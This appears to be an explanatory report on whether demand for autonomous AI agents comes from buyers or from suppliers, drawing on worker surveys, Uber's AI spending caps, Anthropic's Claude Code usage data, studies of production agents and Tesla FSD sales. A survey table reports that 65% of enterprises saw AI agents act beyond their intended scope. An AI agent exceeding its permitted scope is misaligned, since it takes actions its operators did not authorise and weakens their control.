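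Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that firms neglect such tools an "informal assessment", and accept that the market may correct itself if the tools are profitable. In their 2019 paper *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise wrote that they lacked "definitive evidence" that companies were directing resources toward the wrong kind, as MIT Sloan reports. A correction might be slow because, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, once one approach is ahead it is hard to switch to another, even a more productive one.

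Replacing workers is also different from giving AI more autonomy. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* extends a 2025 classification by Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Restrepo, which sorts technologies by their effect on workers' tasks. One hypothetical product in the paper is an aircraft maintenance system that tells an untrained person exactly what to do. The system makes a trained mechanic's expertise unnecessary, but a person still performs every physical action. Conversely, an AI that searches the scientific literature overnight without supervision could make a researcher's skills more valuable. Evidence that companies favor replacing people is therefore only indirect evidence that they favor autonomy.

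### How much involvement workers want

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Each worker gave a recorded interview about their job and AI, then rated only tasks they knew. A separate group of 52 AI experts rated what agents could do.

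The workers first rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the whole task. The average was above 3 for 46% of tasks, even though the survey had prompted workers to think about losing their jobs and about which tasks they enjoyed. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. The usual reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, just 17% of tasks averaged above 3.

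A second question used a five-level scale of human involvement, from H1, where the AI needs no collaboration, to H5, where a person is essential throughout. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and less for 25.6%.

Shao and colleagues describe these levels as the ones workers desired, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers are partly predictions about the technology. A worker who had only used a weak chatbot might answer H3 but be happy with H1 once a better system arrived. Lack of trust was the most common worry among workers who expressed negative views, ahead of losing their jobs. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately.

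The survey offers some evidence that suppliers pay little attention to these wishes. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks their products might do. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers were less keen to automate. However, the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted to hand over and tasks they wanted to keep, which suggests that the start-ups were indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them.

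They may have had good commercial reasons, because the employer usually pays. An editor may want to keep control of every sentence, while the publisher would pay for a system that needs no editor. Sometimes the worker wants more automation than the employer does, as when a clerk would gladly hand over the invoices but the finance director insists on approving them. Freelancers who buy their own software are both worker and buyer, so their choices would be better evidence of demand than survey answers from either group.

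### Usage targets and spending caps at Uber

Employers can also push AI on their own staff. ITPro's *Uber's eye-watering AI bill shows enterprises are still measuring AI success* describes how Uber encouraged employees to use AI and introduced a leaderboard that tracked their use. In April 2026, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had spent its annual AI budget in four months. The practice of using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing".

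Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. According to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*, 95% of Uber's engineers were using tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and agents were writing about 10% of its code. By August, Naga was saying that the tokenmaxxing era was ending, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. Uber had also reduced the price it paid per token.

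The spending before the cap is poor evidence of what AI was worth to Uber. Engineers did not pay for the tokens, and the leaderboard gave them a reason to use more. If an overnight run cost $60 and produced code worth $20, an engineer could still gain by starting it. AI companies recorded the spending as revenue, and anyone counting tokens would have seen agent use rise rapidly.

The cap is better evidence of demand, because Uber chose it after seeing the bill. Willison (2026) calculates that under the cap an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. If an engineer's output is worth roughly what the company pays for it, tools at that price need to raise output by about 11% to be worthwhile. The $36,000 is a maximum rather than an average, and employees can get permission to exceed it. Uber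 was evidently willing to pay a lot for coding agents, but not to cover everything its engineers would use at no cost to themselves.

One company's experience doesn't show how common such targets are. Uber's managers were also customers, so their enthusiasm counted as demand as long as they kept paying. Supply push better describes what happened inside the company, where management supplied tools that the staff had not asked to pay for. The cap also limits tokens rather than autonomy, so an engineer could stay below it by supervising an agent more closely or by leaving a cheaper model to work alone.

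### Products relabeled as agents

Some suppliers market products with little autonomy as agents. The consultancy Gartner calls this "agent washing", the rebranding of assistants, chatbots and older automation software as agents. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's June 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were genuine. Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear benefits. In The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, a Gartner analyst says that many uses sold as agentic do not need an agent.

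These figures are a consultancy's estimates. The first depends heavily on where Gartner draws the line between an agent and an assistant, and the second is a forecast. Relabeling is ambiguous evidence. Sellers use the word "agent" because they think it attracts buyers, which suggests some demand for autonomy, or at least for its reputation. But if a relabeled chatbot sells well and its customers are satisfied, they may have needed only a chatbot. Either way, counting products described as agents will overstate how much autonomy has increased.

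Gartner (2025) also encouraged software companies to build agents, telling their executives in August 2025 that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind competitors. It predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. A company that follows such advice is acting out of fear of its rivals, possibly before any customer has asked for an agent.

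Customers can also expect more from products than their experience supports. In an October 2025 survey of marketing technology leaders, Gartner found that 45% of those testing or using agents thought suppliers' products fell short of the promised results. Yet 89% expected their agent projects to bring significant benefits. Purchases based on such expectations are real demand, but that demand may not last if the benefits don't appear.

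### Armies as buyers

Military procurement fits neither explanation well. An army is willing to pay for autonomy, sometimes because it needs to act faster than any office does, but it doesn't buy in an ordinary market. It can describe a weapon that nobody sells, pay a company to develop it and be the only customer. Kline and Rosenberg considered military inventions distinctly different from commercial ones, so they left them out of their account of commercial innovation.

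The United States Congress made an unusually explicit demand for unmanned vehicles in its defense authorization act for 2001. It set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed the goal for ground vehicles. The act also asked for "remotely controlled" technology, which removes the crew but still needs a human operator, so even this demand was only partly for autonomy.

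Government demand does not always lead to the inventions it is meant to encourage. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that applications for the most influential wind power patents fell sharply just as government policies created a market worth billions of dollars. Military research can act as a supply push for civilian products. The Pentagon's research agency held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and several engineers who took part later worked on Google's self-driving cars.

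### How much customers already pay

The simplest reply to the supply-push view is that customers are spending a lot of money. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) counted $100 billion in combined annualized revenue (roughly a recent month's sales times twelve) for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, or about $8 billion a month. Forecasters with strong records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

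Investors' money and developers' ambitions can get a model built, but they can't make other companies keep buying it. Revenue on this scale therefore rules out the strongest form of the supply-push view, in which suppliers build AI that hardly anyone wants. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, in which developers decide what to build and buyers then pay for the parts they find useful.

Some of the revenue may also depend on subsidized prices. If investors cover part of the cost of each token, customers buy more than they would at full price. The total also includes spending driven by usage targets, like Uber's early in the year. Neither subsidies nor targets could easily account for most of $100 billion, but both make it harder to predict how much customers would pay if prices rose and managers watched their bills.

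The total also combines payments for agents with payments for chat, writing help and other uses that leave every action to a person. Even the payments for agents don't reveal *D*. Users of Claude Code, for example, pay nothing extra to turn approval off, so their choice shows how much autonomy they want when it is free.

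## How much autonomy users and companies give AI agents

Most Claude Code sessions don't use all the autonomy available, even though it costs nothing extra. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers often set strict limits too. But people have handed AI much more work over the past year, so the remaining limits might reflect either what buyers want or only what they can trust AI to do so far.

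### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's researchers studied whole Claude Code sessions, which they could follow because Claude Code is the company's own product. They also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's public API, the service through which other software sends requests to Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link one call to the next. Claude classified both sets of records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them.

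A turn in Claude Code starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions. People returning from the holidays may also have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

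Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. If an invoicing agent takes 40 minutes to prepare a month's bills and a faster version takes ten, the clerk still checks the work once, but the turn is a quarter as long. Running several agents at the same time also shortens turns. The rise in the longest turns is fairly good evidence that some users were letting Claude Code work alone on bigger jobs, since faster models would have shortened those turns. The steady median is weaker evidence that ordinary users had not changed their habits, because cautious new users could have hidden a change among the others.

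### What changes with experience

The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose gradually with experience, from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

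This account is plausible, but automatic approval could also have risen because the users who favor it were more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes their habits. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 are still using the product after 750 sessions, automatic approval will have risen from 20% to 40%. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted an independent agent from the start.

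How much autonomy users give an agent depends on their experience with the subject as well as with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took an average of about ten actions per user request, with about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve in expert sessions.

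An expert here is someone who understands the problem, whether or not they can program. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce, and notices when it gets a month-end case wrong. Such a person can give fuller instructions and check the result more quickly, so the chaining model would predict longer runs of unchecked work. However, Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their requests, and a precise request may lead to more actions simply because it contains more instructions.

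The same research found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. In Feng and colleagues' terms, Claude Code is therefore often closer to a collaborator or a consultant than to an agent that works alone, even when nobody approves its individual actions. These averages exclude sessions without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

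### Agents that other companies build

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there, for example when the agent was only analyzing a message someone had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure may also leave out some human review, because a customer's employees could check the finished work in another program, where Anthropic would not see them.

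The 73% figure is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't mean that 73% of companies keep a person involved. An agent that repairs software may make 200 tool calls on one job, while an agent that sends a reminder makes two, so the repair agent counts a hundred times as much in a sample of calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

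Human involvement was lower for complex goals, even though complex jobs offer more chances to go wrong. Claude found human involvement in 87% of the calls that served the simplest goals, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of those that served the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving each of 300 steps is a lot of work. People with complex jobs may also be more experienced. Firms would produce this pattern if they removed checks where checking takes the most time, as the chaining model assumes.

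Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Not every group fits the idea that people reserve autonomy for safe tasks. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy, although it scored only 2.2 for risk and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

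Companies that use Claude's API are more likely to hand over whole tasks than people who chat with Claude directly. According to a report from the Anthropic Economic Index, just over half of conversations on Claude.ai involved learning, feedback or working through a task together, whereas most API use was automated. Part of the difference comes from the API's purpose, which is to let programs send requests without a person typing them.

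### Whether models could handle more

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have jumped with each better model if ability alone set the limit. This suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the tool or bringing it more ambitious work.

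Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Even the 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn was much shorter than that.

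The smooth growth is evidence that something besides the model affects autonomy. It is weaker evidence that the models had unused ability, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. Anthropic was also improving the rest of the product daily. The staff figures may simply reflect newer models making fewer mistakes, which would have given people less reason to intervene. In that case, autonomy would have risen along with ability instead of lagging behind it.

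Anthropic warns against comparing its turn lengths directly with METR's estimate. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and Claude may finish the same task much faster. METR's tests also have no real consequences, and a 50% success rate is far below what most firms would accept for unchecked work. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, an AI that completes half of five-hour tasks will complete 90% of 46-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take about four minutes. Whether there is an overhang therefore depends on the success rate the user needs.

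Newer models have moved all of these limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Under the same assumption, the model would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 14 minutes. An overhang measured in early 2026 could since have grown if users' habits changed more slowly than the models, or shrunk if they changed faster.

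All of these usage records come from one supplier, Anthropic, and the best of them cover one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers can run tests and undo changes, so they may reasonably give an agent more freedom than a lawyer or an accountant would. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers believe they could safely use it more, although it published the definitions and weaknesses of its measures.

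### Short runs in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that have working agents and a survey of 306 people who build them. Of those surveyed, 86 had systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields. The study ran from April to November 2025, so it predates the strongest models of 2026.

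Sixty teams with deployed systems reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. The number was at most ten for 68% of the teams and fewer than five for 47%. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the overall sequence of work in advance. For instance, an agent that handled insurance approvals always looked up the patient's coverage, checked whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It could decide how to do each part but not choose different parts.

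Prototypes and research systems in the survey ran for more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues infer that teams tighten control as they approach production, but it could also be that the more autonomous projects never get that far. Either way, autonomy that works in a demonstration often doesn't reach customers.

The interviews suggest that this is because reliability was teams' main development problem, and they often found it hard to tell whether an agent's work was correct. They dealt with this by limiting the harm a mistake could do. For example, one agent investigated faults in a company's computer systems but could only read data and write reports, so engineers had to make any changes. Teams also tended to release agents to employees first, because a complaint from an employee about a wrong answer does less harm than one from a customer.

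One team let its agent explore without constraints while converting programs to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. The agent worked in an isolated copy of the company's environment, and its output had to pass automated checks before anyone could use it. A single case can't establish a rule, but in this one mistakes were easy to detect and could do little harm.

Speed mattered less than the argument about human delay suggests. Of 53 teams, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer or had set no limit, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed immediate responses. An agent that takes five minutes is still much faster than an employee who has other things to do. Most of these teams could wait for a person to approve the result without losing a sale, so the pressure to remove that person comes mainly from wages. Many respondents built agents to save labor, with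 80% citing higher productivity and 72% citing fewer hours of human work.

The findings on design complexity are mixed. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models as supplied, without further training. Seventeen wrote their own software around the model instead of adopting a ready-made framework, partly because the basic loop was simple to write. But 59% of the 22 teams that answered a question about models combined several in one system. Some sent easy tasks to a cheaper model or needed a separate model for speech. Others kept an old model running because instructions written for it did not work with the new one, which made the system more complicated without adding a feature anyone wanted.

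Pan and colleagues also report that 83% of respondents who had evaluated an alternative, such as conventional software or human work, preferred the agent. This is some evidence of demand for agents, even heavily limited ones. However, only 39% of teams that had deployed an agent had compared it with any alternative. The respondents had all deployed agents, so the figure excludes people who tried an agent and gave it up because an alternative worked better.

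The samples are small, and Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and events about agents. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points for the 68%, which is based on 60 answers, and about 20 points for the 59%, which is based on 22. The results suggest that short, supervised runs were common among working agents in 2025, but they don't establish the exact share of companies that used them.

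### Changes in company trust during 2026

More recent surveys show companies interested in autonomy but uneasy about it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers whether their companies let agents change production systems, the ones that customers or staff use, when the changes have passed automated tests but no person has reviewed them. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said in August that they allowed this or expected to within a year, down from 75% in July.

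The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with such agents. Only 32% of that group already allowed specific low-risk agents or changes to bypass human review, and another 24% were working toward it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

A fall of 19 points in a month is surprisingly fast for a decision that usually involves rewriting software and company policy. VentureBeat's two surveys asked different, self-selected groups of people, which may partly explain the change. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share fell even further among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which reported an earlier round, put the share at about two-thirds of 157 companies. Together, the rounds suggest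 unsettled opinion more clearly than a lasting retreat.

In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Despite this reason for caution, Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that companies in VentureBeat's July data that had suffered such a failure were moving faster toward removing human review. They may have been careless, or their failures may have done little damage. Companies eager for autonomy may also release more agents and therefore see more failures, in which case the failures did not cause the eagerness.

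Other surveys find a similar mixture of use and worry:

| Survey | Who answered | Use or plans | Worries and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, June 2026 | 1,100 developers and other technology workers | Use of agents had risen sharply in a year | Most organizations limited autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security |
| EMA, September 2026 | Enterprises | Already using agents | 65% had seen an agent act beyond its intended scope |
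| Help Net Security report, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers | Over half said their AI could act on its own | 87% said their controls needed to work better |

These results come from *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026), *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), and *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). They are hard to compare because "acting on its own" could mean anything from sorting email to paying suppliers. But the last row suggests that many companies granted agents autonomy before they were satisfied with their controls.

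*Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about their companies' readiness for autonomous AI. Experienced Claude Code users, by contrast, approved more actions automatically. An engineer responsible for a whole company's network has more to lose from a bad action than a programmer who can undo an edit, and may know more about what could go wrong.

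There are also technical reasons for doubt. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents had improved noticeably in safety and calibration (how well an AI's confidence matches its accuracy) but little in consistency. An inconsistent invoicing agent might bill a contract correctly during the trial and incorrectly a month later. A firm could then learn less from each successful test, and would have reason to keep checking even after a good run.

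### Fewer agents, with narrower jobs

Some large companies have cut the number of agents they use. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, published in *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2026) describes how Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it believed would bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products. Salesforce also sells agents, so supply push may partly explain its early enthusiasm.

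The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then stopped because the count didn't show whether the agents were useful. It now looks at whole business processes instead. Like Uber, which introduced spending caps, Kyndryl began by encouraging heavy use of AI and later asked what it was getting in return.

A company can reduce its number of agents without giving them less autonomy. If Salesforce replaced 50 agents that each drafted one kind of email with one that ran the entire correspondence, the number of agents would fall but autonomy would rise. The reduction is better evidence of less complexity than of less autonomy, since each agent needs instructions, access rights and someone to maintain it. However, complexity depends more on the connections between agents than on their number.

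From the beginning, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan looked for work for agents that was frequent, took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents handle well. It is introducing agents in about ten areas and has had the most success with sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on its by-products. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other product lines.

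This is real demand from a buyer that measured the results before expanding. The demand is for an outcome, cheaper and faster invoicing, which a company could pay for whether or not a person approves each bill. Lazzaro chose companies that ranked highest for their use of agents, so their experience is probably a poor guide to firms whose projects failed completely.

### The growth in delegated work

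While companies were setting limits, AI was doing a growing share of the work at the companies that develop it. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In October, Infobae cited an Anthropic securities filing in reporting that the share had passed 90% in September and that engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

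The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how closely people supervise it, since an engineer could in principle read every line. But the increase in volume makes that unlikely. Suppose an engineer contributed 50 lines a day in 2024 and can review 300 lines an hour. At 45 times that output, reading everything would take seven and a half hours a day. Anthropic's engineers probably read a smaller part of each change than they used to, or leave some of the review to AI.

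Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a more direct measure of autonomy. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. If the company used the same method throughout, the increase is probably too large for generous ratings to explain all of it.

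Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

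Anthropic is also an unusual buyer. It understands its models better than any customer does, has early access to them, and can have the people who trained a model fix its faults. It also competes in a field where a few months matter. The argument from competition predicts the most autonomy under these conditions, so a mining company or an accounting firm may follow more slowly or not at all.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, is a broader measure of what AI can do without help. It consists of 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's result on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

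When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months, though the tests also used stronger scaffolds. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Such an increase can create demand for unsupervised work without any change in what buyers want. The average project in the index is worth $600. Suppose a client gives each project to an AI first, spends $50 worth of time judging the result, and hires a professional for $600 if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the price of the AI, the client's average gain per project is the success rate times $600, minus $50.

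| Model | Score on the index | Average gain per project from trying the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | −$35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | −$25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | About $0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $198 |

The client in this example would have refused the AI in 2025 and would use it for every project a year later. But even with Fable 5.2, the client has to inspect each result, because nearly three in five are worse than a professional's. The index therefore supports demand for letting an AI work alone until it finishes, but not yet for accepting its work without checking it.

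The projects also leave out part of what employees do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. Unlike a freelancer with a complete brief, an employee may have to find out what the manager wants and which colleague has the files before starting. An AI could do well on the index and still need a lot of human involvement in an ordinary job.

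### Wanting control or lacking trust

A company that insists on approving every invoice may be afraid of mistakes, or it may want to make the decision itself. The difference matters for predicting demand, because better AI would remove only the fear. The earlier condition for removing a check, which compared the saving *S* with the expected loss from errors, needs another term, *K*, for what the firm would pay to keep the decision in human hands even if the AI never made a mistake. If *L* now covers everything an error would cost the firm, it drops the check when

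S > p × L + K

Suppose that two firms would each save $20 a job by no longer checking an AI's work, and that each error they miss would cost them $5,000. The first firm places no value on control beyond avoiding errors, so its *K* is zero. The second firm's *K* is $30 a job. If the AI makes one error in a hundred jobs, the expected loss is $50 a job and both firms keep the check. At one error in a thousand, the expected loss falls to $5 and the first firm drops the check. The second would keep it even if the AI were perfect, because its *K* exceeds the $20 saving. In a survey taken at the higher error rate, both firms would report limiting autonomy, and their answers would not show this difference.

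Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a lack of trust limits how much autonomy buyers give agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named reliability as their main problem and gave agents more freedom where mistakes did little damage. Software engineering, where people can test results easily, accounts for the largest share of agent activity on Anthropic's API. If most buyers valued control for its own sake, they would have less reason to relax it where mistakes do little damage or results are easy to test.

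However, some human involvement would probably remain even if agents were perfectly reliable. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped to consult its user, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to request approval or confirmation. Even an agent that never makes errors has to be told whether a customer would prefer a polite reminder or a firm one. This may also be why users make 70% of planning decisions.

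People who buy agents seem to expect humans to stay involved. In a survey by Dynatrace, respondents said people currently verify 69% of decisions by AI agents, and they expected a long-term balance of about 60% human involvement in business applications. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring such systems, so it has an interest in this answer. Respondents may also have been predicting how reliable AI will become, rather than saying how much human involvement they would want if it were reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest that human review could last as a deliberate design principle, though their interviews can't show whether teams would keep it once they no longer needed it.

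A guarantee would distinguish the two motives better than another survey would. If a supplier promised to repay every loss from an agent's errors, and customers believed it, *L* would fall close to zero. Firms that still kept approval on would either value control itself at more than *S* or fear losses that money can't repay, such as a damaged reputation. The supplier could offer the guarantee to a random half of its customers and compare how many in each half switched approval off.

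Existing records could also help show why a firm keeps an approval step. If a clerk has rejected one in 50 of an agent's invoices, the step is catching errors and the firm has an ordinary reason to keep it. If the clerk has properly examined 30,000 invoices and rejected none, distrust is a much weaker explanation, and the firm may be keeping the step out of habit, for legal reasons or because someone wants the final say. The records would have to include how long the clerk spent on each invoice, because a clerk who approved everything unread would also have rejected none.

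Researchers could also follow the same firms as they move to a better model, which VentureBeat's separate samples don't allow. Firms that were held back by a lack of trust should require approval less often within months of a measured fall in errors. If Claude Code users still make about 70% of planning decisions as models improve and users gain experience, they probably want to make those decisions themselves.

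## Whether drivers and passengers pay for autonomy in vehicles

Carmakers sell several levels of autonomy at published prices, so their sales can show how much people will pay to do less of the driving. The results so far don't fit a simple rule. Most of Tesla's new customers in North America pay for a system they have to watch constantly, while BMW and Mercedes-Benz have withdrawn systems that let drivers look away from the road. In San Francisco, passengers have paid more for driverless taxis than for taxis with drivers.

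### Who has to watch the road

The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. The levels depend on the role left to the person, as do those that Feng and colleagues proposed for software agents.

| Level | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver, with warnings or help with either steering or speed | Blind-spot warning, cruise control |
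| 2 | The driver, while the car steers and controls its speed | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The car, but the driver must take over when asked | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The car, which needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The car, on any road a person could drive | None on sale |

Carmakers also use the unofficial name "Level 2+" for advanced Level 2 systems, many of which let drivers take their hands off the wheel but require them to keep watching the road. A higher level doesn't always mean a more capable car. Tesla's Level 2 system can drive across a city under supervision, while the first Level 3 systems could only follow slow traffic on certain highways.

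### What people said they would pay

In surveys, interest tends to fall as autonomy rises. Carrier Management (2023) describes a survey by S&P Global Mobility in which 69% of 7,732 people wanted Level 2, 65% wanted hands-off highway driving and 61% wanted a self-driving car. S&P Global's *2025 ADAS & Autonomous Driving consumer analysis*, based on nearly 8,000 people, again found that the simplest driving aids were the most desirable. These questions measured interest, so someone who would pay $10,000 counted the same as someone who would take the feature only if it were free. Few people in the 2023 survey had experienced self-driving.

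Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, asked 1,260 Americans to choose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, energy use and automation. They estimated from these choices that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation, a difference of about $1,400. Many people would pay nothing for full automation, while a significant share would pay more than $10,000.

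An older survey in five countries, reported by CBT News, produced much lower figures:

| Country | Full autonomy | Highway autopilot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $780 | $538 | $242 |
| Canada | $618 | $255 | $363 |
| Germany | $1,016 | $431 | $585 |
| China | $555 | $383 | $172 |
| United Kingdom | $826 | $355 | $471 |

People in every country surveyed said they would pay more for the more autonomous version, which supports the demand-pull view. But some buyers now spend more than the amounts people gave. The amount Americans said they would pay for full autonomy would cover less than eight months of Tesla's supervised system at its current price. Tesla's customers are unusually interested in this technology, and people may also value it more once they have tried it.

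### Three in four new Teslas

Tesla charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, 75% of its new cars in North America came with the system, up from 55% in the previous quarter, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Worldwide, Tesla counted 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier. This total includes people who bought the system outright, and about half of the users pay monthly. If all the monthly subscribers paid the American price for a year, Tesla would receive about $1 billion from them.

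Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the count excludes free trials. It also warns that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Hundreds of thousands of people are therefore paying monthly for a system that does most of the driving but still needs their attention.

Tesla hasn't published its cancellation rate, so we don't know how long subscribers keep paying. Starting from the 75% of new North American buyers who take the system, a 2% monthly cancellation rate among new subscribers would leave 59% of buyers with it after a year, and a 10% rate would leave only 21%.

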